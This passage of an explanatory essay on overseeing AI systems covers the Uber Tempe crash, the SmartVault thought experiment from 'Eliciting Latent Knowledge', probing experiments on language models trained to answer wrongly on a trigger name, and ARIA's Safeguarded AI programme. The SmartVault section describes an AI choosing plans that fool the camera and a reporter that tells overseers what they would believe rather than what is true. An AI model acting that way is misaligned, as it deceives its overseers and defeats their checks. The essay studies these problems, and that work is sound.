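The driver had much less information about the system. A tablet showed the route and the car's movement. Uber had designed the system to delay emergency braking because a false alarm could cause an extreme and unnecessary manoeuvre, and the company relied on the driver to step in. But the system didn't alert the driver when the delay began, and its first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact.

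But the driver could have seen the woman without the predictions. The NTSB found a clear line of sight from 5.6 seconds before impact, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The driver had been looking down for most of those seconds, and phone records show that a television programme was streaming. A display of predicted paths would not have helped a driver who wasn't looking, and reading it would have taken an attentive driver's eyes off the road.

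Engineers might have found the problem earlier by comparing old predictions with what people did next. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and test drivers told investigators they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. If the logs covered those encounters, they probably contained similar errors. Until the autumn before the crash, a second employee in each car also monitored its path on a laptop and noted unusual events, but Uber then gave those tasks to the driver.

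After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In a simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. The result is good evidence that the engineers had found the faults behind this crash, but weak evidence that the new version would avoid others, since the engineers already knew what it had to predict.

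### The diamond in the SmartVault

In Tempe, investigators could compare the predictions with what happened. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center consider a harder case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their thought experiment, the prediction is perfectly accurate, but the overseer still can't tell whether the plan is good.

An AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of machinery that protects a diamond. A learned model predicts what a camera pointed at the diamond would record after any sequence of actions, and the AI searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

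Suppose one sequence lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video shows the diamond safely in place and breaks no known rule. The camera will later record the same scene, so comparing the recording with the prediction would only confirm the prediction. The search may even favour such sequences, because it selects for videos that look good, whether or not the diamond is still there.

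To predict the video so accurately, the model probably has to represent the theft somewhere in its latent state. An obvious way to get this information out is to train a second network, called a reporter, to read the latent state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would supply the right answers in cases where they know them.

Unfortunately, two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One, the direct translator, reports what the model represents. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe:

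| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place, in full view | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | "Gone" | "Still there" |

People can label only the first two cases correctly, so training doesn't favour the direct translator over the human simulator. If they label the third case from the video, training favours the human simulator.

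The simplest reply is to add more cameras and sensors. That makes overseers harder to fool, but a strong enough planner might find actions that fool every sensor at once. Another reply is to give people AI assistants that help them investigate and label more cases correctly, but a reporter could then learn to simulate a person with an assistant. Engineers could also favour simpler reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person. That fails if the model represents the world so differently from people that translating is more complicated.

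Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that works even in the worst case, and for each proposal they could describe a situation in which it fails. They allow that simple methods might work in practice. An ordinary probe may be enough if a network represents "the diamond is there" much as people do. The Alignment Research Center held a prize competition in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals but no complete solution.

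Later experiments have mostly used language models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues searched a model's activations for a feature that, like truth, takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. The search needs no human labels, so a reporter can't learn to copy them. On average, answers read from the feature were somewhat more accurate than the model's own. But Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many other features meet the same condition. When they added a character's opinion to the text, the method could find the opinion instead of the truth, which is close to the human-simulator problem.

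Alex Mallen and colleagues had more success in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the question. Probes could still often recover the right answer, even on questions harder than those the probes were trained on. This suggests that a direct translator is sometimes easy to find. However, the researchers could check the probes against known answers, which an overseer of the SmartVault could not do.

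### Proving a plan safe

Dalrymple and colleagues want to replace most human inspection with mathematical proof. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system, or its output, meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

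For the warehouse robot, the specification might be that the chance of hitting a person in the next hour is below one in a million. The verifier would have to prove this for every future the model allows, not just the few that a planner simulated. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI came up with the plan, so the AI can be completely opaque. People don't have to follow the proof either, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

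Someone still has to check the model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (no model) to level 5 (the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed). A black-box simulator trained on data is at level 1, which presumably includes most of the latent models in today's planners. Level 3 requires cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires models that are provably consistent with the laws of physics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this kind of work among its priorities, but says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

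One objection is that the world may be too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that an AI could be seriously dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case accurate world models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form as hard to read as the SmartVault's. A safety proof also has to cover everything that could go wrong, while a dangerous plan needs only one route that works. Their more convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people examine them.

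Human behaviour is especially hard to predict, so the model can allow for a range of actions, and the plan must then be safe for all of them. Suppose a worker might walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and the robot needs one second and one metre to stop. To guarantee that it never touches anyone while moving, the robot must stay 2 + 1 = 3 metres away from people at full speed. In an aisle narrower than that, it must slow down for everyone it passes. The guarantee is easy to understand, but it slows the warehouse's work.

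Another objection is that concepts such as harm are hard to define in a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches need a formal objective too, and that many useful specifications are narrow. For example, engineers could build a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. For broader concepts, one option they give is to write the specification in logic but let a neural network decide whether a term such as "harm" applies. In the SmartVault, that network might learn to recognise videos in which the diamond seems to be present. The verifier could then correctly prove that the video will look fine, even if the diamond will be gone.

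A proof also covers only what is in the model. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not include.

Proofs have traditionally taken a lot of expert work, even for fairly simple software. This objection is much weaker now that AI systems have become better at writing proofs.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple designed and led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was meant to build support for deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a model and a specification. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers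 awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine British research teams that would work on such guarantees.

The programme has since changed course. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple says he stopped funding specialised AI to write the models and proofs because general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon be able to do much of this anyway. The £18 million for the specialised AI went to software tools for modelling and proof instead.

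ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Its *Safeguarded AI* web page lists eight new projects, which share £22 million, on problems such as containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Nora Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple, writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that another reason for the change is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

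Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because engineers can state exactly what a program is supposed to do. In an American military programme, formally verified software on a helicopter has already withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But the move to cybersecurity postpones the harder question of whether anyone can model a warehouse or a road well enough. The earlier projects on physical systems are continuing. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

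The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. The programme is therefore also funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

Ammann also wants software to check, while a system is running, whether new observations still fit the model. In Tempe, such a monitor might have detected that an object was moving steadily towards the car's lane even though the car kept predicting it would stay still.
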